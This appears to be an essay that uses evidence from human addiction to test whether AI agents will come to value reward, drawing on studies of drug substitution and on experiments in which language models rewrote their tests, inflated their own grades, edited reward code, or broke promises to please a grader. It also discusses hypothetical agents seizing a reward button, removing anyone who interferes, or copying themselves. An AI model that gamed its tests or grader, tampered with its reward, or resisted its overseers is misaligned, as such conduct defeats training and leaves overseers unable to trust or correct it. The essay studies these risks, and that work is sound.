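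The same review describes a 2016 trial with 202 people who had long injected opioids. After six months, hydromorphone had done about as well as heroin at reducing their use of street heroin. The main measure was the number of days participants said they had used street heroin, and on that measure the review reports this result only for those who followed the treatment plan.

In *Hydromorphone Hopes*, a study of people starting supervised hydromorphone treatment in Australia, one participant called the drug "exactly the same" as heroin and another said it was slightly different but no worse. A third participant had tried two small shots of heroin since starting treatment and concluded he didn't need it. Some participants felt nothing at first, probably because they had a high tolerance or their doses were still low.

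Methadone can replace heroin because it activates the same receptors and so prevents withdrawal, but it provides only part of what injectors want. *A chance to stop and breathe* reports on interviews with 29 NAOMI participants, 11 of whom had received methadone. Those 11 were disappointed not to get an injectable drug, though they saw some benefits in methadone. If they had wanted only to avoid withdrawal, an adequate dose should have satisfied them. The missing part is presumably the rapid high of an injection.

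Many of these people were satisfied by a different molecule with the same effect, so "heroin-shard" is a misleading name for what they had acquired. They were not attached to heroin itself, but the baby in the juice example is supposed to want juice itself. A closer comparison would be a baby who was equally happy with anything that tasted the same.

### From one kind of drug to another

Someone who wanted reward of any kind should also accept drugs that feel quite different. Shapira, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *The switch from one substance-of-abuse to another*, interviewed 592 people in addiction treatment in Israel and found that about three quarters had at some time replaced their preferred drug with another illicit one. People who preferred heroin described 351 such occasions, turning to street methadone in 36% of them, prescription opioids in 18%, cocaine in 17% and cannabis in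 9%. Across all preferred drugs, about 65% of the replacements came from the same broad group as the original.

We would expect the preference for similar drugs if people want a particular effect, but withdrawal may explain much of it. A heroin user who can't find heroin needs an opioid to avoid getting sick. Most of the heroin users who reported switching were attending methadone centres, and these patients were especially likely to name street methadone as a substitute. But a minority switched to cocaine, which neither feels like heroin nor relieves withdrawal from it. At least on those occasions, they accepted a quite different reward, though perhaps only as second best.

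Cannabis users turned to synthetic cannabis (34%) more often than to alcohol (16%). Withdrawal is a less obvious explanation here, so this is somewhat better evidence that people look for a similar effect.

If addicted people wanted reward in general, those who gave up one drug should tend to become addicted to another. But in a large US survey, 13% of people who had recovered from one substance use disorder had developed a new one about three years later, compared with 27% of those who had not recovered. Fox News' *Former addicts may be at lower risk of new addictions* reports that the recovered group still had less than half the risk after the researchers adjusted for other differences. It also quotes the psychologist Olaya García-Rodríguez, who said that the idea of substitute addictions has little support.

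People who recover may have had milder problems or better reasons to quit, and the adjustment can't remove all such differences. The result still counts against the view that addiction leaves people with a general craving for reward that they must satisfy in some other way. It is also hard to reconcile with Turner's remark that cocaine strengthens the pursuit of rewarding activities, unless that effect fades when people stop using cocaine.

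Some substitution does occur. *Component Model of Addiction Treatment* cites a study of recovered cannabis users in which 26% reported an increase in other addictive behaviours, 39% a decrease, and 21% a mixture of both. *Everything is kind of the same except my mind is with me* (Beaugard, Walley and Amodeo, 2024) studied people in early recovery from opioid or stimulant addiction who used cannabis as a substitute. In *Substitute Behaviors following Residential Substance Use Treatment in the Western Cape*, 50 people in South Africa named behaviours that had replaced their drug. The most common were love and relationships (24 mentions), caffeine (11) and eating (9), and almost nobody named alcohol or cannabis.

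A list of what these people took up in place of the drug doesn't favor either theory, because both can explain it. A shard theorist can say that their other values grew once the drug was gone, and someone who thinks people seek reward can say that they found reward elsewhere.

Getting more of one drug also doesn't necessarily reduce the use of another. *Effects of Heroin Self-Administration on Cigarette Smoking* (Mello, Mendelson and colleagues, 1980) found that people smoked more cigarettes while they were taking heroin. If they had been trying to reach a fixed total of reward, they should have smoked less. But someone who wanted as much reward as possible would want both, and heroin may make cigarettes more enjoyable.

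### When heroin does nothing

Naltrexone and naloxone block opioid receptors, so someone who injects heroin after taking either one still has the drug, the needle and the ritual but gets little or no effect. In *Opiate antagonists and the modification of heroin self administration behavior in man*, Altman, Meyer and colleagues studied eight heroin addicts in a hospital for ten days. The addicts injected all the heroin available to them when they had not taken a blocker, but almost completely stopped after taking one.

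This is strong evidence that they had not been injecting for the drug or the ritual itself. It is also evidence against a rigid habit, which should have lasted longer. But the sample was only eight people, and they were in a hospital, where there are far fewer cues and temptations than on the street.

Outside the hospital, many people seem to stop taking naltrexone rather than give up heroin's effects, while others buy methadone on the street. Unlike methadone, naltrexone blocks the euphoria without relieving withdrawal. *Use of Pharmacotherapies in the Treatment of Alcohol Use Disorders* reports that treatment depends on the patient's motivation and on support to keep taking the medicine, and that a major review had not found naltrexone tablets superior to other treatments. A monthly injection, which patients can't skip from day to day, has done better.

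Rats also mostly stop working for injections that no longer contain the drug. In *Contrasting effects of the α7 nicotinic receptor antagonist methyllycaconitine*, rats pressed a lever about 170 times a session for heroin, but only about 20 times after several sessions in which they got salt water instead. The researchers had also removed the tone and light that used to come with the drug, so this result doesn't separate the drug's effect from the ritual of taking it as cleanly as a blocker does.

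Cues can trigger drug seeking even when they aren't its goal. In *A Novel Assay Allowing Drug Self-Administration, Extinction, and Reinstatement Testing*, mice gave up pressing a lever for heroin once it stopped delivering it. They pressed more again when the cue returned, and after a mild stress, the smell of a predator. The renewed pressing fits shard theory's claim that context activates wants, but it fits incentive salience just as well.

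### Is wanting the effect the same as wanting reward?

The evidence on opioids suggests that users want the drug's effect. They accept other drugs that feel the same, and most stop using opioids when a blocker removes the feeling. They are less willing to accept a different kind of drug. Shard theorists can say that addicts have a shard for the drug's effect, but it is less clear that an addict with such a shard is not a reward-seeker.

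The shard theorists' reply doesn't work if reward means pleasure or relief. Heroin users want the drug largely for a feeling, and they stop wanting it when a blocker takes that feeling away. They may want a particular feeling and not pleasure in general, as someone can love jazz without loving all music. But if they give up everything else for that feeling, they are still choosing reward without doing the task that would normally earn it. Turner's argument about credit assignment doesn't rule this out, because drug users often have the feeling in mind when they take the drug.

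If reward means the dopamine signal, the shard theorists have a stronger case. An opioid blocker can't settle this, because it removes the pleasure, the relief and any rise in dopamine all at once, but a dopamine blocker is more useful. *Heroin and Cocaine Intravenous Self-Administration in Rats* reports that high doses of a dopamine blocker stopped rats from working for cocaine but only slightly reduced their responding for heroin. The blocker can't simply have left the rats unable to press, or they would have stopped pressing for heroin too. At least in these rats, heroin kept most of its appeal without a normal dopamine signal, so they were probably not seeking the signal itself.

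Cocaine remains ambiguous because dopamine contributes so much to its effects that blocking the signal also changes the drug experience. Drug classes also overlap. *Enkephalin as a Pivotal Player in Neuroadaptations Related to Psychostimulant Addiction* describes studies in which naltrexone, an opioid blocker, reduced craving and drug use in people dependent on amphetamine and weakened the drug's subjective effects. In another study, naltrexone did not change the pleasant effects of cocaine. Some drugs that feel different may therefore depend partly on the same chemistry, which would make switching between them easier even for someone who wanted a particular effect.

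It is doubtful that any such result could refute shard theory. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, a defender replied that the best way to refute the theory was to disprove its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. The theory rules out few values, because it allows people with different reward histories to want very different things. It can explain addicts who want the drug by a drug-shard, and addicts who want the high by a shard for the high. The footnote about pleasure covers even those who want pleasure for its own sake.

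The theory does make a riskier prediction about how such wants arise. If past rewards create them, an addicted person should want effects they have already experienced, or things they associate with those effects. Someone who valued the reward signal itself wouldn't need that experience. A heroin user with that value should switch to an unfamiliar drug as soon as they believed it released more dopamine, even if it had no other appeal. The substitution studies can't test this, because many of the people in them had already used several drugs. If heroin users did switch for that reason alone, shard theorists could still posit a shard for dopamine, but Turner could no longer use the juice example to explain why addicts don't value their reward signal.

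## Do the replies carry over to artificial agents that can change their own reward?

The shard theorists' replies rely on features of human life. People can turn down a first dose, they can learn from one bad evening that they can't do mathematics well on ketamine, and babies are thinking about juice when they taste it. Artificial agents differ on each point. Their closest equivalent to taking a drug is reward tampering, which means changing the code, data or sensor that sets their reward. For example, a coding agent tampers with its reward if it rewrites the tests that grade its program so that every program passes.

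### Who decides what the agent tries

Someone who doesn't want to try heroin can refuse it every time. An AI in training also chooses what to do in each attempt, but the trainer decides how many attempts it makes, and each one involves some randomness. A person who accepted one in 10,000 offers of heroin would probably never try it, but an AI with the same chance of tampering with its reward on each attempt would do so about 100 times in a million attempts. To have a 90% chance of never tampering in those million attempts, the AI would need a chance of about 1 in 10 million on each one.

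What those cases do to the policy depends on how common tampering already is. Take a policy with two options, tampering and doing the task, and call the chance of tampering p. Under the trash robot's learning rule, an attempt that tampers moves the weight up by (1 − p) times its reward, and an attempt that does the task moves it down by p times its reward. If we weight each change by how often it happens, we get:

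expected push = p(1 − p) × (reward for tampering − reward for the task)

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) derives an equivalent rule, in which the update to each option is its probability times its advantage, meaning how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose tampering brings a reward of 10 and the task brings 1, so the gap is 9. With a step size of 0.01, and assuming that every update equals the average one, training goes like this:

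| Chance of tampering now | Expected push per attempt | Attempts until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | about 111,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | about 11,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.09 | about 1,200 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.81 | about 150 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.25 | 0 |

Raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes half of the 111,000 attempts. A trainer who checked the model's behaviour at that point would see almost nothing wrong.

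Geodesic, an AI safety research group, uses a smaller gap of 0.2, because its hypothetical model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly while cheating always earns the reward. At that gap, the climb from 1 in 10,000 would take about 5 million attempts. A model that starts out rarely cheating learns the honest solution first and looks fine for a long time, but it switches to cheating with enough further training. In simulations with small random samples, some runs learned to cheat early even from starting points where the average run stayed honest.

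Turner expects an agent to learn to value its task first and then protect that value. In Geodesic's model, learning the task first only delays the cheating. But the agent in that model has no foresight, so it can't predict the effects of cheating and decide against it.

If an agent is unlikely enough to tamper with its reward, training never reinforces tampering. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task so hard that every attempt failed. The reward stayed flat because there were no successes to reinforce, and the write-up concludes that reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already does sometimes. This supports the reply that people avoid addiction by never taking the first dose, provided the agent's refusals to tamper are reliable enough.

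A trainer can also inspect each attempt and punish tampering, which nobody does for most drug users. Suppose the task earns a reward of 1, and a tamperer who gets caught receives −10 instead of 10. Tampering then earns less reward than the task, on average, if the trainer catches more than 45% of cases. Below that rate, training still favours tampering, and even above it, training may favour the kinds of tampering that the trainer tends to miss.

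### How one attempt can undo seven refusals

Many language models learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at one task, and the training program credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the same family of methods as the trash robot's rule.

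Suppose a network makes eight attempts at a task. In one it tampers with its reward and gets 10, and in each of the other seven it does the task honestly and gets 1. The average is 2.125, so the tampering attempt gets a credit of +7.875 and each honest attempt gets −1.125. The network therefore becomes less likely to do the task honestly, even though it did so in seven of the eight attempts.

There is a serious problem with applying the refusal reply to models in training. A person who turns down heroin isn't changed when a stranger accepts it. When training scores a group of attempts against each other, however, the refusals lose credit if one attempt tampers with its reward. Foresight can make tampering rarer, but once it happens, the update weakens whatever reasoning led the other attempts to refuse.

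Common versions of the method also divide each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards take only two values, the weight on each successful attempt is the square root of the ratio of failed to successful attempts. One success among eight attempts gets a weight of about 2.6, and one among 64 gets about 7.9. The size of the reward cancels out, so a model that set its own reward to a million would get no larger an update than one that set it to 10. If addictive drugs work by being very large rewards, this kind of training has no counterpart to them, although it gives extra weight to rare successes.

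### What happens when every attempt tampers

If all eight attempts tamper and get 10, the average is also 10, and every attempt gets a credit of exactly zero. The same happens if none of them tampers and all get 1. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − pᴺ

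If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tampering, about 1 in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will include both attempts that tamper and attempts that don't. That share rises to 99% when the chance of tampering is 50%, then falls to about 8% when the chance is 99%. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise finds that the learning signal is largest when half of the attempts succeed.

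In Redish's model of addiction, every dose increases the drug's value, even when the user fully expects it. Subtracting the average reward removes this effect, so an artificial agent is reinforced less and less for tampering with its reward as tampering becomes normal.

This doesn't undo the model's behaviour, because an update of zero leaves it unchanged, more like a settled habit than a growing craving. An occasional honest attempt at the task earns less than the group's average, so such attempts become rarer still. The model also stops getting better at the task, since equal rewards don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

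If one attempt alters a grader that all eight share, and all eight then get 10, the subtraction leaves the attempt that tampered with no credit. Training therefore reinforces tampering only when it raises an attempt's reward above the rewards of the other attempts.

### When the learning happens

A brain keeps learning throughout life, so a dose of cocaine can change the user the same evening, but most deployed AI models have fixed weights. *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* discusses o3, an OpenAI model that users caught lying and cheating, and notes that a deployed model receives no reinforcement-learning reward, except perhaps in occasional experiments or from users' thumbs-up ratings. If such a model found the file that once held its reward and changed it, the change wouldn't make it more likely to do so again, so any tendency to tamper would have to come from its training.

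If the trash robot's weights are fixed, it also loses its reason to leave its button alone, because pressing the button can no longer change its values. It still gains nothing by pressing the button unless it already wants to.

Grietzer's ketamine example doesn't carry over well to language models in training. The man in the example is safe because he remembers the bad evening. A language model in training usually carries nothing from one attempt to the next except the changes to its weights. It can't remember that tampering spoiled its work, and those changes won't reflect the damage if the tampered reward was high. An agent that kept notes between attempts could have the same protection as the man.

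A network with fixed weights can still respond to reward if reward is one of its inputs. In an online discussion of Turner's essay, a commenter compared two networks that choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The first network doesn't receive its past rewards as input. It learns to pull the left lever, and if the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. The second network has memory, receives its past rewards as input, and has been trained on many such swaps. After about five failures, it switches levers without any change to its weights.

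The same simple training method can produce both networks. Turner's 2023 note limits his essay to model-free methods like this one, but the example shows that such a method can train a network that tracks reward as it goes along. A coding agent that runs tests, reads its score and tries again resembles the second network. A defender of Turner can answer that the second network has learned to find the lever that gives reward, and that nothing in its training taught it to interfere with how the reward is given.

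### Language models think about reward from the start

Turner explained his 2025 change of mind about language models in a note added to the essay. He wrote that he had not understood how pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, would make thoughts about reward possible from the start. He added that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts", but only evidence can settle the question.

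The juice argument rests on two claims, that credit goes to whatever the learner was thinking about and that the baby was thinking about juice. Turner's note does not dispute the first claim, but the second no longer holds for language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that its models represent their graders, the automated processes that score their outputs. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the reward the model earned.

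For the same gap in reward, the expected push on such thoughts is about 475 times as large at a frequency of 5% as at 1 in 10,000. Credit is also less precise than in Turner's pizza story, where it goes to the thoughts that led to the bite. Mishra and colleagues show that GRPO gives the same credit to every token, or piece of text, in an attempt. If the model writes "the tests probably check the format" and then solves the problem, that remark gets as much credit as the line of code that solved it.

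But indiscriminate credit reinforces thoughts about reward only if they occur more often in successes than in failures. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and each success gets a credit of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the model thought about the grader in three successes and one failure, those thoughts gain a total credit of 1. If it thought about the grader in two successes and two failures, or in all eight attempts, they gain nothing.

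*Physics of RL* (2026) models what happens when thinking about reward does help. Each training environment has its own tricks, which are of little use in others, but thinking about what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the model, the rarer such thoughts are at the start, the more varied the training must be for them to become dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting frequency. Turner had allowed for something like this when he wrote about agents trained on both mazes and sonnets.

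The result depends on the assumption that thinking about reward helps the agent on average and carries over between environments at least as well as other skills do. One reader objected that such thinking might just rely on the skills for each task. If it did, and thinking uses resources, the agent would do better to improve those skills instead. The model also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, which its author concedes is unrealistic.

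Geodesic's model suggests that if two ways of thinking earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start crowds out the other. An AI that mostly thinks about its tasks when training begins would then keep doing so. But if thoughts about the grader have even a small advantage, they eventually crowd out thoughts about the tasks, as Finnveden argued about learners in general.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether such thoughts affect what a model does. They trained two copies of a model on fake documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

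The experiments used versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version also sided with the grader on coding style more often than earlier ones did, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed relatively little.

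Reinforcement learning made this model more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. This is evidence against Turner's 2022 expectation, though it comes from only one training run. The result doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because the model may satisfy graders as a means to something else.

The juice argument's account of learning still applies, but it leads to a different prediction. If a model is often thinking about what the grader will accept when reward arrives, it should come to care about what the grader will accept. Much the same applies to a drug user who is thinking about the high when the reward arrives.

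### Agents that learn more like brains

Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to learn more like brains than like today's language models. He has in mind model-based agents that use a learned value function to estimate how good each plan is. The reward function is separate code that the programmers write, and it affects the agent only by updating the value function after something has happened.

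Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, uses addictive drugs to show how a person's reward function and value function can conflict. When people refuse a drug for fear of addiction, their reward function would rate the drug as good if they took it, but their value function rates the plan of taking it as bad, and the value function determines what they do. Some people also change their own reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid user may take naltrexone.

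Turner uses much the same story to explain why agents won't wirehead, while Byrnes uses it as a warning. Refusing the drug is sensible to the person who refuses it, but a programmer who wrote the reward function would see an agent ignoring that function, or even rewriting it to suit the agent's current goals. Training can't correct some plans in time, such as an agent's plan to copy itself to another computer, because the update comes only after the agent has acted.

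The essay responds to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, for agents that learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rate or exam results. Byrnes points out that an agent rewarded for a user's steps could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker. The agent would have tampered with a sensor, but it might want a high step count rather than reward itself.

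Byrnes adds that language models are a poor guide to agents that can change their own reward. In pretraining, a language model learns to write what people write without receiving any reward. People, by contrast, imitate others because they want to, and Byrnes traces that desire to past reinforcement. Because a language model learns from human writing in this way, it may inherit people's reluctance to cheat along with their ideas about reward, whereas an agent that learned only from its own rewards would start with neither.

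### A reward button as an addictive drug

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers what would happen if programmers connected a brain-like agent's reward to a button on the wall. He thinks the agent would come to want the button pressed, just as people and animals come to want an addictive drug after a few doses. The programmers could then offer to press it in return for work. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, because a capable agent would try to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere.

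To become addicted to its reward button, an agent must first receive the button's reward a few times, since hearing about the button isn't enough. Its other sources of reward, such as curiosity, must be weaker than the button's reward. It also has to see the button being pressed, so that credit assignment can link the reward to an obvious event just before it.

A brain-like agent could learn to tamper with its reward without millions of repetitions. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, Byrnes wants to go back, and he can work out the booking and the bus route without further rewards. Brain-like agents are much more vulnerable in this respect than the two-option policy, which would take about 111,000 attempts and roughly 100 acts of tampering to reach a 50% chance of tampering.

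The agent that Byrnes describes wants the button pressed, which is not the same as wanting reward. It might know that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit and still object to cutting into the wall and shorting the wire, because that would destroy the thing it values most. But if it shorted the wire once, its value function would update and it would want to do it again. Byrnes calls wireheading an attractor because an agent can avoid it indefinitely but tends to keep doing it after trying it once.

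A commenter found this too delicate. He argued that a stupid agent would be happy with a video of someone pressing the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and a slightly cleverer one still would follow the wire from the button. He thought people care about real things because they evolved to, and that an agent relying only on its own reinforcement learning would end up wireheading.

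Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would soon discover that videos bring no reward. As for the wire, he considers himself fairly smart and still doesn't want highly addictive drugs. His example shows that a learner can understand its reward without wanting it. But humans are only one kind of learner, with built-in social instincts and fear of death, so the example doesn't establish that artificial agents will usually turn out the same way.

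Another reader pointed out that many addicted people want to stop wanting the drug, so an agent might come to regard its desire for the button as foreign and try to remove it. Byrnes answered that people feel this way because the drug competes with their many other drives, and that his plan switches those off first. The evidence from addiction supports Byrnes here. Most rats prefer saccharin to cocaine when they can have either, but rats work hard for cocaine when it is their only option, and an agent with a single source of reward is in a similar position.

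Programmers could also hide the button. They would pause the agent after it sends an email, score the email, and deliver the reward before the agent notices anything. Byrnes expects that sending a good email would then simply feel satisfying to the agent. Turner's fake lollipop illustrates the same idea, that credit can't go to something the learner never represented. Even with the button hidden, Byrnes thinks such an agent would want to copy itself onto the internet and gain power.

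### Would a better predictor of reward want reward?

Seth Herd, who spent 23 years in computational neuroscience studying the brain's reward system, thinks that shard theory describes simple reinforcement learners well but people badly, because people reflect on what has made them feel good and develop theories about it. He expects that more advanced agents, with better networks for predicting reward, will work out what reward is and make it their goal.

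Herd thinks people pursue reward even when they make sacrifices, but calculate it poorly. Most people say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which would give them a life of perfect simulated experiences. Herd suggests that the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs many vaguer pleasures. An agent that added up its future rewards more accurately would be more likely to enter.

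The disagreement with Byrnes comes down to how an agent values something it has never tried. Suppose the task brings a reward of 10 and tampering would bring 100. There are then three cases:

- A brain-like agent that has never tampered may value tampering at 0, even if it knows about the 100, and so it does the task.
- If that agent tampers once, and learning moves the value a fifth of the way to the reward, the value rises to 20. From then on, it prefers tampering.
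- An agent that ranks plans by the reward it predicts, and predicts correctly, values tampering at 100 and needs no first dose.

Byrnes accepts that the third agent would wirehead. He has written that a value function that perfectly matched the reward function would lead to wireheading, and that programmers should therefore want learning to stop short of a perfect match. Turner also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to maximize predicted reward, would wirehead, but he doubts that any real system will resemble it. All three therefore agree that an agent that chooses by accurately predicting its own reward would wirehead, but disagree about whether training produces such an agent.

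Herd's argument requires an agent that is motivated by the reward it predicts. Byrnes can predict that cocaine would give him intense feelings, but the thought of taking it hardly motivates him, because the part of his brain that judges plans learns little from what he reads. An artificial value function could have the same limitation, or it could be better than a brain's at applying general knowledge to things it has never tried, in which case Herd would be right about it.

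Another commenter objected that some very rational and capable people give up reward for things they care about. Herd can say that they miscalculated, but any sacrifice could be explained that way, which makes his view of people hard to test. He is also less worried about language models than his argument might suggest, because he expects developers to give them explicit goals long before they could develop a general desire for reward.

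### Which replies apply to which agents

The replies fare differently for four kinds of agent:

| Reply | Language model in training | Deployed model with fixed weights | Brain-like agent | Agent that plans by predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners can refuse the first dose | Only if refusals almost never fail | Yes, and one lapse doesn't hook it | Yes, until the first lapse | No |
| Learners come to want what they were thinking about | Yes, but this can include the grader | Keeps whatever training left it with | Yes, for example the button | No |
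| Learners notice the harm before a habit forms | Rarely, without memory between attempts | Not needed | Yes, if the harm shows quickly | Only if the harm lowers predicted reward |

The replies work best for the agents most like people, as we should expect of replies designed to explain people. Even for those agents, they work only until the first lapse. A company might run thousands of copies of an agent, and one lapse could change all of them if they shared what they learned, rather than hooking only one copy, as it would if each learned separately, like people.

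Language models in training are the hardest case for the shard theorists, because the trainer keeps sampling, a rare success at tampering can undo many refusals, and the models already know what reward is. But they also inherit human attitudes to cheating, and a trainer can punish the tampering it catches. No one can calculate which of these factors matters most without knowing how often real models tamper at the start of training, how much they gain by it and how often they get caught.

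## What have artificial agents done when they could tamper with their reward?

Researchers have begun to measure this by giving agents a way to tamper with their reward and counting how often they use it. The earliest tests put simple agents in tiny simulated worlds. In one that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, an agent earned reward for every tomato plant that looked watered to it. It could water the plants one at a time or step into a bucket that made them all look watered, and the learning programs the researchers tried came to prefer the bucket. An agent can learn to corrupt its own sensor this way without any idea of reward, because training strengthens steps towards the bucket, just as it could give the trash robot a reflex to press its button.

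In a 2024 study called *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that set their reward. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the models sometimes rewrote that code, although nobody had trained them to. They did so in fewer than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining them to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review cautions that such a series of tasks is artificial and may not arise in ordinary training.

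*Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gamed tasks in milder ways without the series, after only reflecting on their earlier attempts. When the researchers added such reflection to a training method, GPT-4o-mini even edited its own reward function. Memory of earlier attempts helped these models find ways to cheat, whereas it protects the man in the ketamine example.

### Four possible targets

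When a model edits its reward function, we know that it tampered but not what it was after. It might want the reward number, its grader's approval or a passed test, or it might be repeating a trick that training has strengthened. As with heroin users, one way to find out is to change part of what the act brings and see whether the model still does it:

| What the model is after | The usual trick stops earning reward | The grader starts to favour a new style | The model can overwrite its score unseen |
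|---|---|---|---|
| A practised trick | Carries on | Takes no notice | Only if that is the trick |
| A passed test | Tries another way to pass | Takes no notice, if the tests ignore style | Has no reason to |
| The grader's approval | Stops | Adopts the style | Has no reason to |
| The reward number | Stops | Adopts the style | Does it |

Exploiting a flawed test is weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a model with any of these targets might do it.

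### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control their reward in one of three conditions. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarize news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was the reward.

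Africa and Ting first prove that cheating brings the most reward. Suppose a top grade always brings a reward of 1 and honest work brings at most r, which is less than 1. A model that always gives itself top marks earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, the highest possible total. If it does honest work once and then returns to top marks, it earns at most r + γ + γ² + …, so it loses at least 1 − r. For example, if an honest summary brings a reward of 0.2, writing one before returning to top marks lowers the model's total by 0.8. The proof identifies which behaviour earns the most reward, but it doesn't show what training will make an agent want.

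The models trained for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, one of the two methods Turner names in his 2023 note. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at around 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Its grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 on average, compared with 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflated grades earned nothing. So ordinary overconfidence accounted for more than half of the inflation, and control of the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it still got 75% of the sums right.

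This is wireheading by the usual definition, but it is weak evidence about the models' goals, because writing a high number always brought both a high grade and high reward. The experimenters could have separated these by announcing after training that low grades now earned the reward. A model whose goal was reward would then have switched to writing low numbers, while a model acting out of habit would have kept writing high ones.

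The poor summaries don't show that the models preferred reward to the task either, because a model could write a good summary and still give itself top marks. The grade a model gave itself determined how strongly training reinforced both the summary and the grade. Since that grade no longer depended on the summary's quality, training didn't favour good summaries over bad ones.

### Models that can rewrite their tests

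In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could solve the problems honestly or cheat by rewriting the function that ran the tests, though the researchers never suggested rewriting it.

The models rewrote the tests in many attempts from the first training step. Most of these attempts failed because the models' own programs couldn't pass the new tests. After about ten steps, the models largely gave up cheating and tried to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing, and this soon became their dominant strategy. Both models went through the same three stages in all five repetitions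 of the experiment.

Whether and when the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward they got from honest work. On easier problems, Phi never went back to cheating, though Llama still did. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could affect each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to cheating. Rats, too, are much less interested in cocaine when they can choose something sweet instead.

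Models don't always learn to cheat when they can. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to teach Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to exploit flaws in coding tasks. The models learned this very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since a model that rarely cheats at first is rarely rewarded for cheating and so learns it slowly.

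Wu and Tang also tried to catch the cheating during training. Without any countermeasure, Phi rewrote the tests in 99.9% of attempts after training and Llama in 78.9%. When another language model judged each attempt and the trainer penalized those that looked like cheating, the rates were 31.6% and 23.6%. Their own method measures how strongly a model's internal activity resembles its activity when reading about shortcuts, and gives less credit to attempts that score high. With it, the rates were 24.9% and 15.1%.

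The shortcut measure might be evidence about the models' target. It tracked cheating better than similar measures Wu and Tang built for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. A randomly chosen cheating attempt would score higher on it than a randomly chosen non-cheating attempt about 97% of the time. They conclude that the models represent cheating mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, not as a strategy aimed at the evaluator.

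The sentences used to define a shortcut make that conclusion doubtful. One describes closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closed tickets, while the contrasting sentence describes fixing the underlying problem. A measure built from such pairs could equally be detecting the pursuit of a score or a preference for easy work, so we can't tell from it which one the models had learned.

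### Does rewarded cheating spread?

A model that has learned only a trick should use it in situations like those where it learned it, while a model that has learned to pursue high scores more generally should show this in its behaviour elsewhere too.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave one model character training based on assigned rules and another model character training based on rules grounded in values. Both then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. One later evaluation used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The model with assigned rules cheated on 52% of one group of these tasks, and the model with value-grounded rules cheated on 13%. After ordinary coding training, the figures were 0.5% and 6.4%, respectively.

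Reinforcement learning didn't produce much cheating here unless it rewarded cheating, and the model's earlier training strongly affected how far cheating spread. The models also cheated when they no longer had the tools they had used in training. But they were still passing coding tests, so they may have learned only to pass tests by any means.

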